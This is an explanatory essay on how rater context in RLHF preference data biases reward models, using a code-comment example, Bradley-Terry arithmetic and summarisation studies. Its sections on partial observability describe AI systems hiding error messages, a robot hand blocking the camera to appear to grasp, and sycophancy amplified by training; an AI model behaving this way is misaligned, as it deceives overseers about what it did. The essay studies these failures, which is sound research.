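# When human raters judge AI output in the conversation but someone else reads it later: rater error in preference data and its effect on reward models

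## What do raters see, and who reads the output later?

Companies train AI models partly on human judgement. A rater reads two outputs that a model wrote for the same request and picks the better one, and training then steers the model towards the kind of output that raters pick. But a summary, an email or a piece of code often ends up with someone who never saw the conversation that produced it, while the rater usually had that conversation on the screen. The output that looks better to the rater may be worse for the later reader, and only the rater's preference enters the training data.

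Suppose a user tells a model that its code sets X to Y when it should set X to Z. The model corrects the line and adds a comment (a note in the code that the computer ignores and people read) that says "X now set to Z as requested". This reassures the user, but it puzzles a programmer who opens the file a year later and cannot see the conversation. The programmer does not know who made the request, what X was before, or whether that matters, and the comment does not explain why Z is the right value. Google has apparently encountered this habit, since its instructions for its coding tool Gemini CLI, which the programmer Simon Willison extracted from the source code, include the line "NEVER talk to the user or describe your changes through comments". *Weird system prompt artefacts* (nilenso, 2026) conjectures that the model uses the code as a second chat window.

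The user is the requester, the person who asked for the output and took part in the conversation. The code with its comment is an artefact, an output meant for use outside the conversation, and the programmer who reads it a year on is its later reader. Neither of them meets the rater, a person whom a developer pays or asks to judge model outputs, usually by choosing the better of two. Suppose a rater compares two versions of the corrected code, one with the comment and one without. The rater has just read the user's complaint and may well prefer the version with the comment, because it answers that complaint.

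### From comparisons to a trained model

The training method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) describe it as three steps, which developers often repeat as the model changes.

For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model built to follow instructions, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and had them rank four to nine outputs per request (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). Ranking four outputs yields six pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine yields 36. Together, these comparisons form the preference data.

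The developers then fit a reward model to the preference data. The reward model is a language model whose final layer has been replaced so that it takes in a request and an output and returns a single number, the output's score. Training adjusts the model until the outputs that raters chose tend to score above the ones they rejected. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a rater prefers one output. The developers can then use the reward model in place of raters to score outputs that no person has read.

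In the last step, the policy (the language model people will eventually use) writes outputs, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy towards outputs that score highly. Ouyang and colleagues also subtract a penalty when the policy drifts far from its starting point. Each round in their set-up consists of one request, one response and one score, so it doesn't include anyone later maintaining the code or forwarding the email. The score can reflect what a later reader would think only if the raters' choices already did.

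### The rating screen

The best-known rating screen comes from Anthropic. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), raters talked with a model in a chat window, so the person judging the replies was also the person who had requested them. At each of the model's turns, the rater saw two possible replies, picked the "more helpful and honest" one, and continued the conversation from there. A conversation typically produced about four comparisons.

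At OpenAI, Ouyang and colleagues drew most of their requests from customers who had typed them into a public test page, then had contractors judge the outputs. The contractors scored each output from 1 to 7, answered yes-or-no questions about it (such as whether it followed the instruction or gave harmful advice), and then ranked the set. They had to guess what the customer wanted, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the guess may be wrong.

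A more recent paper, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), describes an open dataset of about 40,000 comparisons from the chip maker NVIDIA and includes the full guidelines for raters. The raters saw a conversation, averaging three and a half turns of context, followed by two candidate replies. They marked which reply was better and by how much, and explained why in a sentence or two. Under the guidelines, they had to judge the final reply "in the context of the conversation" and watch for contradictions with earlier turns. The user's messages came from public chat logs, but Wang and colleagues had other models rewrite the assistant's earlier turns, so a rater could be reading an exchange that no user ever had in quite that form.

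Commercial products collect preferences too. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, Lambert shows screens from ChatGPT, which offers a user two replies side by side, and from Arena, a public comparison site that does the same but adds a button for ties. A third screen has a thumbs up or down under a single reply. In all three, users judge the replies inside the chat. These screens are direct evidence of what some raters saw, but they may be a poor guide to current practice. Lambert calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of the process and notes that the balance between human and AI-generated judgements in the latest models is unknown.

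### Where the two contexts come apart

The rating context is everything the rater can see and know when judging, and the use context is everything the later reader can see and know. The two always differ a little, but there is a context mismatch only when the difference changes which output is better. For example, in both contexts a program that crashes on opening is worse than one that runs, so there is no mismatch.

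Much of what models write doesn't have this problem, because the reader, like the rater, sees it in the conversation. Someone who asks a chatbot how vaccines work reads the answer in the chat, with the question still in view. A good reply there can refer to an earlier turn ("as in the example you gave"), and a rater who marked it down because a stranger wouldn't understand it would be introducing an error. Bai and colleagues' arrangement suits this case well, because the rater asked the question.

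It is hard to say how much of the output is read by someone outside the conversation. Contractors sorted the requests in OpenAI's reward-model data by type. Of these, 45.6% asked the model to generate a text, 6.6% to rewrite one and 4.2% to summarise one, while 12.4% were open questions and 8.4% were chat. The categories do not record who read the result, and many people ask for a story to read themselves, but more than half of the requests were for text that a requester might pass on.

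The rater of an artefact may know more than the person who reads it later. The rater of the code comment, unlike the maintainer, has read the conversation. Summaries show the same problem more plainly. Ouyang and colleagues published a screenshot of a rater's window, with a news article in one half and a summary of it in the other. If a summary mentions "the second experiment" without having explained the first, that rater can find the first in the article, but someone who reads the summary instead of the article can't. Taking the article away would create a different problem, because the rater needs it to check that the summary is accurate.

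The rater may also know less than the later reader. Wang and colleagues' guidelines treated each conversation as self-contained. The assistant could not refer to files whose content had not been pasted in, and raters had to flag and skip any request that depended on such a file. That rule is sensible for a chatbot without access to files, but code usually joins a larger body of code. A rater who sees only the excerpt cannot tell whether a new function duplicates an old one or whether a comment contradicts something in another file, but the later reader can check because they have the whole project open.

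Casper and colleagues call this partial observability and give an example from robotics. Raters watched flat images of a simulated hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object, because from the raters' angle that looked the same as reaching for it.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens to training when raters see only part of what an assistant did. In one example, an assistant installs software and can redirect error messages so that they never appear. A rater who takes a clean log as a good sign will prefer the run in which the assistant hid the error. In the general model, the rater forms a belief about what happened from what is visible, and chooses according to the value expected under that belief. If G is the true value of a run and G_obs is the value the rater infers, the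 rater overestimates the run by max(0, G_obs − G) and underestimates it by max(0, G − G_obs). Ordinary RLHF pushes the policy to maximise G_obs. Lang and colleagues prove that, if the same events always leave the same visible record, a policy that is best by G_obs but falls short of the true optimum must do at least one of two things. It may look better than it is (deceptive inflation), or it may give up some true value to look good (overjustification). Their example of overjustification is an assistant that produces needlessly long logs because a quiet installation would leave the rater in doubt.

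The comment "X now set to Z as requested" looks much like overjustification, because it makes the code slightly worse in exchange for a visible sign that the model obeyed. The match is incomplete, since a requester who can read the corrected line has little reason to doubt that the model obeyed, and the comment burdens someone outside the conversation. The theorem also assumes an idealised rater. It shows what training would reward if people judged that way, but not how often they do.

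Finally, the rater may judge too early. *RLHS* (2025) studies AI consultants, whose advice can please customers on first reading and prove bad once they act on it. In the experiments, showing raters a simulated outcome before they gave feedback led to more useful advice than asking for feedback immediately. A requester who rates an ordinary chat reply can also judge too early, because they have not yet acted on the advice. Bai and colleagues noticed, for example, that their raters often preferred replies containing web links that did not work, a fault anyone would discover by clicking them. Ouyang and colleagues stopped asking raters to mark outputs as "potentially harmful" because answering took too much speculation about how people would eventually use the text.

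All of these problems can affect a single output. The rater of the code comment has read a conversation that the maintainer lacks, hasn't seen the codebase the maintainer works in, and judges the comment long before anyone needs to change X again.

### Whose error is it?

Suppose the rater does choose the version with the comment. It is not obvious that the rater has made a mistake.

The case against the task designer rests on the instructions designers gave raters. Bai and colleagues largely left raters to decide what "helpful" means, and their longer instructions suggested asking whether a reply was a reasonable attempt to "directly help me", where "me" is the requester. For borderline cases in their final evaluations, Ouyang and colleagues offered the question "which output would you rather receive from a customer assistant", which also has the rater judge as the requester. Wang and colleagues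 asked raters of code to check that it had sufficient comments. A rater who followed such instructions and preferred the code with an extra comment confirming the requester's change did the job as described, even though the designers had asked the wrong question.

But the rater arguably should have known better. Wang and colleagues wanted comments for readability, and their code raters had worked as software engineers, who can be expected to know that code stays in use after the discussion that led to it. Ouyang and colleagues asked raters to infer what the user intended, and a person who requests an email to a client presumably intends the client to understand it. The requester, after a minute's thought, would not want the puzzling comment either. By this standard, the rater chose wrongly even if the only aim was to help the requester. Haste could explain the mistake, since Casper and colleagues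 point out that raters often earn a fixed sum per example and so gain by cutting corners.

The second argument is persuasive when the request makes the purpose of the artefact plain, but it sets a demanding standard for a rater who has a general instruction, a chat window and another task waiting. Designers can direct raters' attention to people other than the requester, as OpenAI's did for harm. When two outputs were harmful in different ways, they told raters to consider the people "most impacted by the task in the real world", and to record a tie if the task left that unclear. The published excerpt of the evaluation instructions has no matching instruction for helpfulness. When the instruction is that general, the designer deserves most of the blame.

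It is unclear how much better instructions would change raters' choices. Casper and colleagues called the choice of instructions "a second layer of arbitrary choice" and knew of no public research on its effects as of 2023. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) listed as open questions whether paid raters follow their instructions or their own values, and whether preferences gathered at work carry over to the people who later use the model. Outsiders can do little to answer these questions for current systems because labs normally keep rater instructions internal, according to Lambert's *Lecture 8*.

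Errors caused by individual carelessness partly cancel across raters, and a second opinion catches many of them. But if the task leads every rater to judge the output from the requester's point of view, they all make the same mistake, and the label error is systematic. Wang and colleagues gathered three to five judgements of each comparison, kept the three that agreed best, and discarded comparisons on which even those three differed widely. That filter would not catch the error if all three raters had read the same conversation and liked the comment, because their judgements would agree.

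## How does judging in the wrong context bias a reward model?

If most raters prefer the code with the comment that confirms the requester's change, the reward model will score such comments higher, and collecting more comparisons from the same raters won't correct this. Both results follow from the formula that turns choices into scores.

### From choices to scores

Let r(x, y) be the score of an output y for a request x, where x includes the conversation so far. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a rater prefers output A to output B depends only on the difference between their scores:

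P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

The function σ turns any difference d into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Adding the same amount to both scores does not change the probability, so the scores for a request have no natural zero.

Training searches for the scores that make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, as follows:

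loss = −average of log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

Here y_w is the output the rater chose, y_l is the one the rater rejected, and the average is over all comparisons in the preference data. The loss is small when chosen outputs score well above rejected ones.

Suppose many raters compare the same two outputs and a share p of them picks A. If d is A's score minus B's, the loss on this pair is −p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log(1 − σ(d)). Its slope in d is σ(d) − p, which is zero when σ(d) = p, so the best-fitting difference is log(p / (1 − p)), the log-odds of the raters' choice. Given enough data and a flexible enough model, the fitted scores reproduce the share of raters who chose each output. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) cites a large body of work showing that this method recovers the true scores when the choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. These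 "true" scores are the ones behind the raters' choices, not the later reader's.

Now take the two versions of the corrected code, one with the comment "X now set to Z as requested" and one without. Write the rater's score as

rater's score = reader's score + b × f

where f is 1 if the output explains the change to the requester and 0 if it doesn't, and b is the extra value the rater puts on such an explanation. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, use the same form for raters who favour a feature unrelated to quality, such as length or a name that signals the writer's gender.

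Suppose, using invented numbers, that the comment lowers the later reader's score by 0.5 and that b is 1.0. Readers would then choose the commented version over the plain one σ(−0.5) = 38% of the time. For raters, the difference in score is −0.5 + 1.0 = +0.5, so they choose the commented version σ(+0.5) = 62% of the time. The reward model is fitted to the raters' choices, so it learns that the comment raises the score by 0.5, when it actually lowers the reader's score by 0.5.

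Nothing in the preference data shows that a rater made this mistake. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects raters' choices but is not an input to the reward model. The person the rater imagined reading the code is hidden context. The conversation usually isn't, because it is part of the input x.

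This bias is also easy to miss. When both outputs contain such a comment, or neither does, b cancels and the rater chooses as the later reader would. The reward model can therefore be right about whether code runs or is well organised and still be wrong about comments. Testing it on new comparisons from the same raters would not expose the error, because those comparisons contain it too.

### Why more raters don't help

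With 100 independent raters, the measured share choosing the commented version would typically fall between 53% and 72%, and with 10,000 it would fall between 61% and 63%. The larger sample estimates the 62% more precisely, but the correct share for a later reader is 38%.

Random label errors, by contrast, shrink the score difference but don't reverse it if they affect fewer than half the labels. Suppose the labels come from later readers, but a fifth of them, chosen at random, are flipped. The share for the commented version becomes 0.8 × 38% + 0.2 × 62%, or about 43%, so the plain version still wins, and the score difference shrinks from −0.5 to −0.3. In general, flipping a share e of the labels turns p into e + (1 − 2e)p, which stays on the same side of 50% when e is below one half. More data makes up for the weaker signal. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports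 a simulation in which Bradley-Terry noise flipped about a third of the labels and the relation between data and performance kept its shape.

A developer who judges data quality by how often raters agree can end up preferring the most biased data. Two raters who each pick the commented version 62% of the time agree 53% of the time, and so do two later readers who each pick it 38% of the time. Flipping a fifth of the readers' labels lowers their agreement to 51%. If b were 2.0 instead of 1.0, raters would pick the commented version 82% of the time, and their agreement would rise to 70%.

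Preference data can be biased even if only some raters make the mistake. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) works out the arithmetic for a different suspected cause, psychological strain on raters. If a fraction f_r of judgements comes from affected raters, and the condition shifts their probability of choosing an output by δ, the average shifts by f_r × δ, however many raters there are. The paper proposes a hypothesis and reports no measured shift, but the same arithmetic applies here. In the code example, δ is about 24 percentage points. The two versions tie if half the raters think of the requester and half think of the later reader, and the commented version wins if most raters think of the requester.

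Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also distinguish this shift from correlation between raters. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation within a group is 0.1, their judgements carry about as much information as 48 independent ones. Raters who share an interface and a set of instructions may well be correlated. Correlation makes the raters' average less certain, but the shift would remain even if their judgements were independent.

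Even a minority of biased raters does some harm. If a fifth of the raters favour the comment, 43% choose it, the same share that random flipping produced. On other pairs, the two kinds of error have different effects. Suppose a comment makes no difference to later readers, so they would choose each version half the time. Random flipping leaves the share at 50%, but the biased fifth raises it to 55%. The reward model then learns a small preference for commenting where it should have none.

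When raters have different readers in mind, the reward model has to combine their views. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that it ranks outputs by their Borda count, the average probability that an output beats the alternatives, if data is unlimited and every pair is equally likely to come up. This rule can ignore how much is at stake for each group. In their example, a college-admissions chatbot learns from mostly wealthy students to say less about a grant for poor students, which helps the majority slightly and hurts the minority badly. Or suppose 60% of raters picture the requester and find a comment in the output mildly pleasant, while 40% picture a maintainer and find it a serious nuisance. If each rater picks the version they think is better, the version with the comment wins.

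### What optimisation adds

So far the error looks modest, since even the biased raters reject the comment 38% of the time. Training the policy against the reward model can turn this mild preference into a habit. The usual objective is to maximise

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π(y | x) is the probability that the policy writes y in response to x, and π_ref is the same probability for the starting model. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model, and β sets the price of moving. Rafailov and colleagues give the exact solution:

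π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is the same for every output to a given request, so it cancels when we compare two outputs. Training therefore multiplies the odds of one output against another by e^(d/β), where d is the difference in their scores.

In the example, d is 0.5. Suppose β is 0.1 and 5% of the starting model's outputs contain a comment of this kind, which is odds of 1 to 19. Training multiplies those odds by e^5, or about 148, so they become 148 to 19, and about 89% of the trained model's outputs contain such a comment. The table compares this with the result if later readers had provided the labels. It assumes that outputs differ only in whether they contain the comment.

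| Source of the labels | Share choosing the commented version | Learned score difference | Outputs with the comment after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later readers | 38% | −0.5 | 0.04% |
| Later readers, a fifth of labels flipped | 43% | −0.3 | 0.3% |
| Raters | 62% | +0.5 | 89% |

The result depends heavily on β. The comments would rise from 5% to about 13% with β at 0.5, and to 8% with β at 1. A developer can therefore limit the damage by raising β, which keeps the policy closer to its starting point, but the policy then also learns less from everything the raters got right.

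Best-of-n, which generates n outputs and keeps the one the reward model scores highest, amplifies the preference without further training. If outputs are otherwise equal, any output with the comment beats every output without it, so the comment appears in the final answer whenever at least one of the n candidates has it. If 5% of outputs have the comment, that happens 56% of the time with 16 candidates and 96% of the time with 64. Under these assumptions, any score difference in the comment's favor has the same effect, however small it is.

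A preference for these comments need not always grow, because real outputs differ in many ways at once. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the exact condition under which any unwanted behaviour becomes more common. If each output of the starting model is given the weight e^(r/β), the outputs that show the behaviour must have a higher average weight than the outputs that don't. So if the starting model mostly wrote these comments in code that was also broken, the low scores for broken code could outweigh the bonus for the comment. When β is small, large scores dominate the average, so a few very highly rated outputs can decide the result.

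Their formula for the size of the change also multiplies the share of outputs with the behaviour by the share without it. This product is zero for a comment style that the starting model never produces, so such a style cannot spread this way. Shapira and colleagues tested the direction of the effect on sycophancy, a model's tendency to endorse what the user already believes. Best-of-n selection made sycophancy more common on requests where the reward model favoured agreement, and less common where it favoured correction.

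Ferrara and colleagues ran a test closer to the worked example, because they set the size of the bias themselves. They added signatures to pairs of AI-written answers, using first names associated with a gender and a race, and simulated 60 annotators whose average bias towards the favoured names was about 1.0, the same as b above. They then trained models with direct preference optimization (DPO), Rafailov and colleagues' method, which fits the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model. One policy used the two kinds of signature equally often before training and used the favoured kind with probability 0.96 afterwards. This is good evidence that a shared bias of moderate size can dominate a model's behaviour. But the annotators were simulated with the same formula that the analysis assumes, so the test can't show how large the bias is when people judge code comments.

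### Raters who see only part of what happened

The worked example assumed that b is positive. Lang and colleagues show how a bias can arise from what the rater cannot see, even if the rater and the user want the same thing. As before, G is the true value of a run and G_obs is the value the rater infers from its visible record. Their averages over all the runs a policy might produce are the policy's true performance J and apparent performance J_obs.

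The theorem about deceptive inflation and overjustification compares the policy with the best apparent performance to the one with the best true performance. It assumes that a given run always leaves the same record and that raters choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula applied to G_obs. It also assumes that the developer has unlimited comparisons, treats them as if the raters had seen everything, and finds the policy with the highest J_obs. Finally, neither policy can be best on both apparent and true performance.

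Under these conditions the best-looking policy must show at least one of the two failures, which have precise definitions relative to the truly best policy:

- Deceptive inflation means that raters overestimate the policy's runs by more on average, and that its apparent performance is higher.
- Overjustification means that raters underestimate its runs by less on average, and that its true performance is lower.

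The proof starts with a single run, where the overestimate minus the underestimate equals G_obs − G because at least one of the two is always zero. Averaged over runs, a policy's mean overestimate minus its mean underestimate therefore equals J_obs − J. The best-looking policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly best policy, so its J_obs − J is larger. Its mean overestimate must therefore be higher, its mean underestimate lower, or both.

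Scott Emmons, who co-wrote the paper, illustrated the two failures to Filan in *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* with a child whose parents have told him to clean the house. The child commits deceptive inflation if he sweeps the dirt under the couch. He commits overjustification if he carries the broom through the living room on every trip so that his parents see it, even though the detour wastes time and they are trying to watch television. Neither definition requires an intention to mislead, since a model can learn both behaviors by trial and error if training rewards whatever impresses the rater.

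Which failure appears depends on how suspicious the rater is. In Lang and colleagues' example of hidden error messages, a rater who seldom suspects that a silent log hides errors will end up rewarding the AI for hiding them. In their example of needlessly long logs, a rater who doubts that a silent log means success will reward the long ones. When the researchers trained policies on simulated versions of these tasks, the behaviour switched at almost exactly the levels of suspicion the theory predicted. Because the raters were simulated and the tasks had only a few possible actions, the experiments confirm the mathematics but give little evidence of how often people cause either failure.

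Adding the code comment could be either deceptive inflation or overjustification. Suppose the plain version is truly worth 0 and the commented version −0.5. A rater who values them at 0 and +0.5 overrates the commented version, and a policy that learns to add the comment shows deceptive inflation. A rater who values them at −1.0 and −0.5 is right about the commented version but underrates the plain one, perhaps because they doubt that the model made the change. The same policy then shows overjustification. Both raters pick the commented version 62% of the time, so we cannot tell from their choices which error they made.

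The theorem also differs from the comment example in a larger way, because Lang and colleagues assume a single rater who has the right values and lacks only information. That assumption fits a rater who cares about the maintainer but wrongly expects them to understand the comment. It leaves out a rater who knows how the comment will read in a year and is judging on the requester's behalf. The theorem doesn't apply to this second rater, who has no false belief, yet the reward model ends up with the same bias. *RLHS* makes a related distinction, treating Lang and colleagues' analysis as covering value within the interaction itself and raters who mispredict what happens afterwards as a separate problem.

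The theorem also does not show how much true performance is lost, or what happens when training stops short of the best-looking policy, as it does in practice. It does not cover records that vary at random. A policy that looks better than it is can still be the best one available, as in a case Lang and colleagues construct. The problem disappears if the rater knows exactly how the policy behaves and reasons perfectly about the consequences, though no real rater does.

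Lang and colleagues consider their assumptions about the rater generous, and expect real judgement to cause problems at least as bad. In one of their examples, no pattern of choices would lead training to the best policy, because a good outcome and a bad one look identical to the rater. Raters in that example would need to see more, since taking more care would not help.

### Why comparisons can't reveal the imagined reader

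A developer can't estimate b from the preference data and subtract it, because the raters' choices depend only on the sum of the reader's score and b × f. A reader's difference of −0.5 with b at 1.0 gives 62%. So does a reader's difference of +0.5 with b at 0, which would mean that the comment is useful and the raters are unbiased. Any other pair of numbers that adds up to +0.5 also gives 62%, so collecting more comparisons from the same raters can't show which pair is correct.

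Ferrara and colleagues prove this more generally. If raters' judgements overlap enough, a developer can estimate from comparisons how much more one rater favours a feature than another does, but not the group's average bias, because raising everyone's bias and lowering the feature's true value by the same amount leaves the probability of every choice unchanged. So a developer could learn that one rater values explanations to the requester by 0.4 more than a colleague does, but not whether either values them too much. Choosing which level to treat as unbiased is what Ferrara and colleagues call "a normative decision", which the developer can't make from the labels alone.

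Even the differences between raters can be hard to recover if the data do not record who judged what. The 62% might come from raters who all lean slightly towards the comment, or from a group in which 62% always choose it and the rest never do. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that pairwise choices alone cannot identify such hidden types of rater, and that rankings of three or more outputs are necessary. Rankings might show two camps, but they would not show that one was thinking of the requester and the other of a maintainer, and they would not help if everyone was thinking of the requester.

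Knowing what raters believe would narrow the possibilities. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose interpreting feedback as a judgment of what the rater thought had happened. If we know that a rater who praised the robot hand thought it had grasped the object, we can infer that grasping the object is good. Similarly, if we knew that a rater preferred the commented code while believing its maintainer would have the conversation, we could conclude that the rater values comments a maintainer can follow, and that a maintainer without the conversation could not follow this one.

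Such knowledge has to come from outside the comparisons, and it may not be enough. Lang and colleagues show that even when the raters' beliefs are known exactly, their choices can fit more than one set of values. In the installation task, a successful run leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages. The rater's choices then depend only on an average of the values of the two cases, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each one is, so a reward model could fit those choices perfectly while placing a very high value on suppressing errors. Similarly, a rater who has read the conversation, and whose instructions never mention a reader who hasn't, may judge the code comment the same way whatever it is worth to such a reader.

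## Do raters who know the background overlook what a later reader will miss?

Raters who know the background probably do overlook what a later reader will miss, but most of the evidence comes from related tasks. The closest is summarisation, where the person checking a summary has read the original but the person using it often hasn't. OpenAI's researchers published three papers on it between 2019 and 2021, and over that time they revised their instructions to account for the later reader.

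### Summaries for people who haven't read the original

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. Raters read the original, saw four candidate summaries and picked the best. The main models learned from about 60,000 such choices for each kind of text. Raters preferred the trained model's summary to one written by a person for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles.

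The researchers found this worrying because the model had mostly learned to copy. It copied whole sentences from the original 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Raters also preferred the original's first three sentences to the human-written summary on 97% of Reddit posts and 89% of news articles.

The raters' preference for copied sentences was partly reasonable. Their instructions told them to penalise inaccuracy and gave them no reason to penalise copying, and a copied sentence is usually true. When the researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries from each model, 26 of the copying model's were accurate, compared with 8 from a model trained to imitate human-written summaries. But they thought accuracy didn't explain why raters preferred copied sentences to summaries written by people. They concluded that the raters were not judging the kind of quality the model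 was supposed to learn, and called this a "mismatch". They suspected that raters were working fast by doing little more than checking whether a sentence appeared in the original. Such habits were hard to catch because the researchers were collecting labels while the model trained.

The mismatch that Ziegler and colleagues reported involved a shortcut, and they did not blame it on raters knowing too much. It is still relevant because only someone who has the original can take that shortcut. A rater can match the summary's sentences to the original without checking whether the summary makes sense on its own. Someone who reads only the summary can't tell which sentences the model copied and needs the text to make sense without the original.

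A year later, much the same team tried again in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). They defined a good summary by how faithfully it conveys the post "to a reader who can only read the summary and not the post", and based their scoring guide on this definition. Raters scored coherence by how easy the summary was to understand on its own. They gave a lower coverage score if someone reading only the summary would miss important parts of the situation. Accuracy was the exception, since raters can judge it only by reading the post.

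That creates an awkward problem of order, because a rater who has read the post can't then unread it to judge coherence. Stiennon and colleagues dealt with this by splitting the task:

1. The rater sees the summaries without the post and writes down what each one seems to mean, which the researchers called a "naive interpretation".
2. The rater reads the post.
3. The rater compares the summaries on a nine-point scale, running from confidence that one is better to confidence that the other is.

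The researchers found the extra step helpful because it brought out ambiguities that a rater might not have noticed after reading the post. They printed a pair of summaries to show how hard the comparisons were, and one of them suggests how this could happen. In the post, a dog owner complains that every flea treatment has failed except Comfortis, which the owner fears may harm the dogs. The summary ends by asking whether anyone has experience "with any of the listed products". Someone who has only the summary will wonder what list this is. A rater who has just read the post may not, because the post names Frontline, Advantage and several others. The summary also claims that fleas are becoming resistant to Comfortis, the one treatment that worked, and nobody could spot that error without the post. A rater therefore needs to judge the summary both before and after reading the post.

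Another of their examples suggests that knowing the post can make a summary seem more complete than it is. The post's author, whose mother left when she was 14, is anxious about shopping for a wedding dress with her future mother-in-law. One summary said only that she expected to turn into a "blubbering baby" and offend her mother-in-law. It didn't mention a dress or a wedding, yet three of seven raters preferred it. The researchers present this as a trade-off between accuracy and coverage, since the other summary misstated the author's doubts. That may be the whole explanation, but the three raters also knew why she might cry, which someone reading only the summary later wouldn't know.

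Stiennon and colleagues didn't measure how much the naive interpretations improved the labels, because they ran no controlled comparison and changed many other things at the same time. They collected labels in batches, paid raters by the hour, trained them on shared examples, answered their questions in a chat room and dismissed those who performed worst. The raters ended up agreeing with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. Simple copying now did poorly on Reddit posts, although Ziegler and colleagues' raters had preferred the first three sentences to almost every human-written summary. The new procedure as a whole probably explains part of that difference. But Stiennon and colleagues had also filtered the posts and the human-written summaries more strictly, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the procedure, let alone the effect of writing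 an interpretation first.

On news articles, the new raters still preferred the first three sentences to the human-written summaries. This time the researchers looked into why, and they largely agreed with the raters. They examined 143 comparisons and found 20 in which raters preferred the first three sentences by three points or more. In 13 of the 20, the human-written summary left out a key point of the article. These summaries were "highlights" from news sites, often written for readers who had already seen the headline, which the dataset did not include. In 10 of the 20, the summary also contained facts missing from the article, which raters assumed were made up.

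These highlights have the same fault as the code comment, because their writers relied on something that a person who sees only the text will lack. The raters noticed the gap because they lacked the headline too, and they might have forgiven it if the dataset had included headlines. Whether they would have been right to forgive it depends on where people will read the highlights. A visitor to the news site reads the headline first and may be better served by highlights that don't repeat it. Some of what Ziegler and colleagues regarded as bad judgement on news articles may therefore have been a fair response to summaries shown without their headlines.

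The rules in the third project mention the later reader explicitly. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) had a model summarise a book in short sections, then summarise 10 to 13 of those summaries joined together, and so on until one summary covered the whole book. Raters were to judge coherence "ignoring the passage", and the guidelines required that the reference of every pronoun be clear "for a naive reader". This reader had some context, since each summary was also supposed to follow on from the ones before it. The rule was useful because the model had to work from these summaries at the next stage, without the passages they summarised.

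The guidelines asked raters to imagine a naive reader but did not put them in that reader's position. Some raters knew more of the book than the researchers had planned. To save time, they worked through its opening sections in one sitting, so they remembered text that the model had received only as summaries. Wu and colleagues expected this not to affect their results, but they later listed it among their mistakes because it complicated their software and gave people a different task from the model's. They did not measure whether raters managed to ignore the passage when the guidelines told them to.

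### Can people set aside what they know?

Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989) tested this directly in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*. They first gave 51 business students reports on eight real companies and asked them to predict each company's 1980 earnings per share. A second group of students received the same reports with the actual 1980 earnings included, and had to guess the first group's average prediction for each company. They earned money for each guess within 10% of that average. Their best strategy was to ignore the actual earnings, because the first group hadn't seen them.

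The informed students couldn't. Their guesses fell between what the first group had predicted and what actually happened. Camerer and colleagues describe the error with a single number, w:

guess = w × (informed forecast) + (1 − w) × (uninformed forecast)

A w of 0 means the informed person has set the extra knowledge aside completely, and a w of 1 means they assume that everyone knows what they know. In an invented example, the first group predicted earnings of $2.00 and the company earned $3.00. An informed student who guesses that the first group predicted $2.40 has a w of 0.4.

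The same formula applies to the code comment, which was worth −0.5 to a later reader in the earlier example. Suppose it is worth +0.5 to someone who has just read the conversation. A rater who sincerely tries to judge for the later reader, but with bias w, will value it at w × 0.5 + (1 − w) × (−0.5), which is w − 0.5. With w at 0.25, the rater picks the commented version 44% of the time, when the correct share is 38%. With w at 0.5, the two versions tie. With w at 1, the share is 62%, the same as if the rater had never considered the later reader. In this example, trying to judge for the later reader therefore corrects the reward model's ranking only if raters give their own view less than half the weight.

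Practice did not obviously help. Of the informed students who worked alone, 19 were paid for accuracy but got no feedback, while another 13 were paid and also told the first group's true average after every guess. The two sets were equally biased. With so few people and only eight companies, this doesn't rule out a benefit from longer training, but it gives little reason to expect that raters will correct themselves after a few examples.

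Trading in a market did reduce the bias. Two groups of nine students traded assets whose payout equalled an earlier group's average prediction, and afterwards their guesses were about half as biased as those of students working alone. The less biased traders seemed to know they were less biased, and they made slightly more than their share of bids and trades, so the others may have picked up some of their better judgement from the prices. Raters usually work separately and can't learn from each other in this way, and reward model training gives their judgements equal weight whether or not they remembered the later reader.

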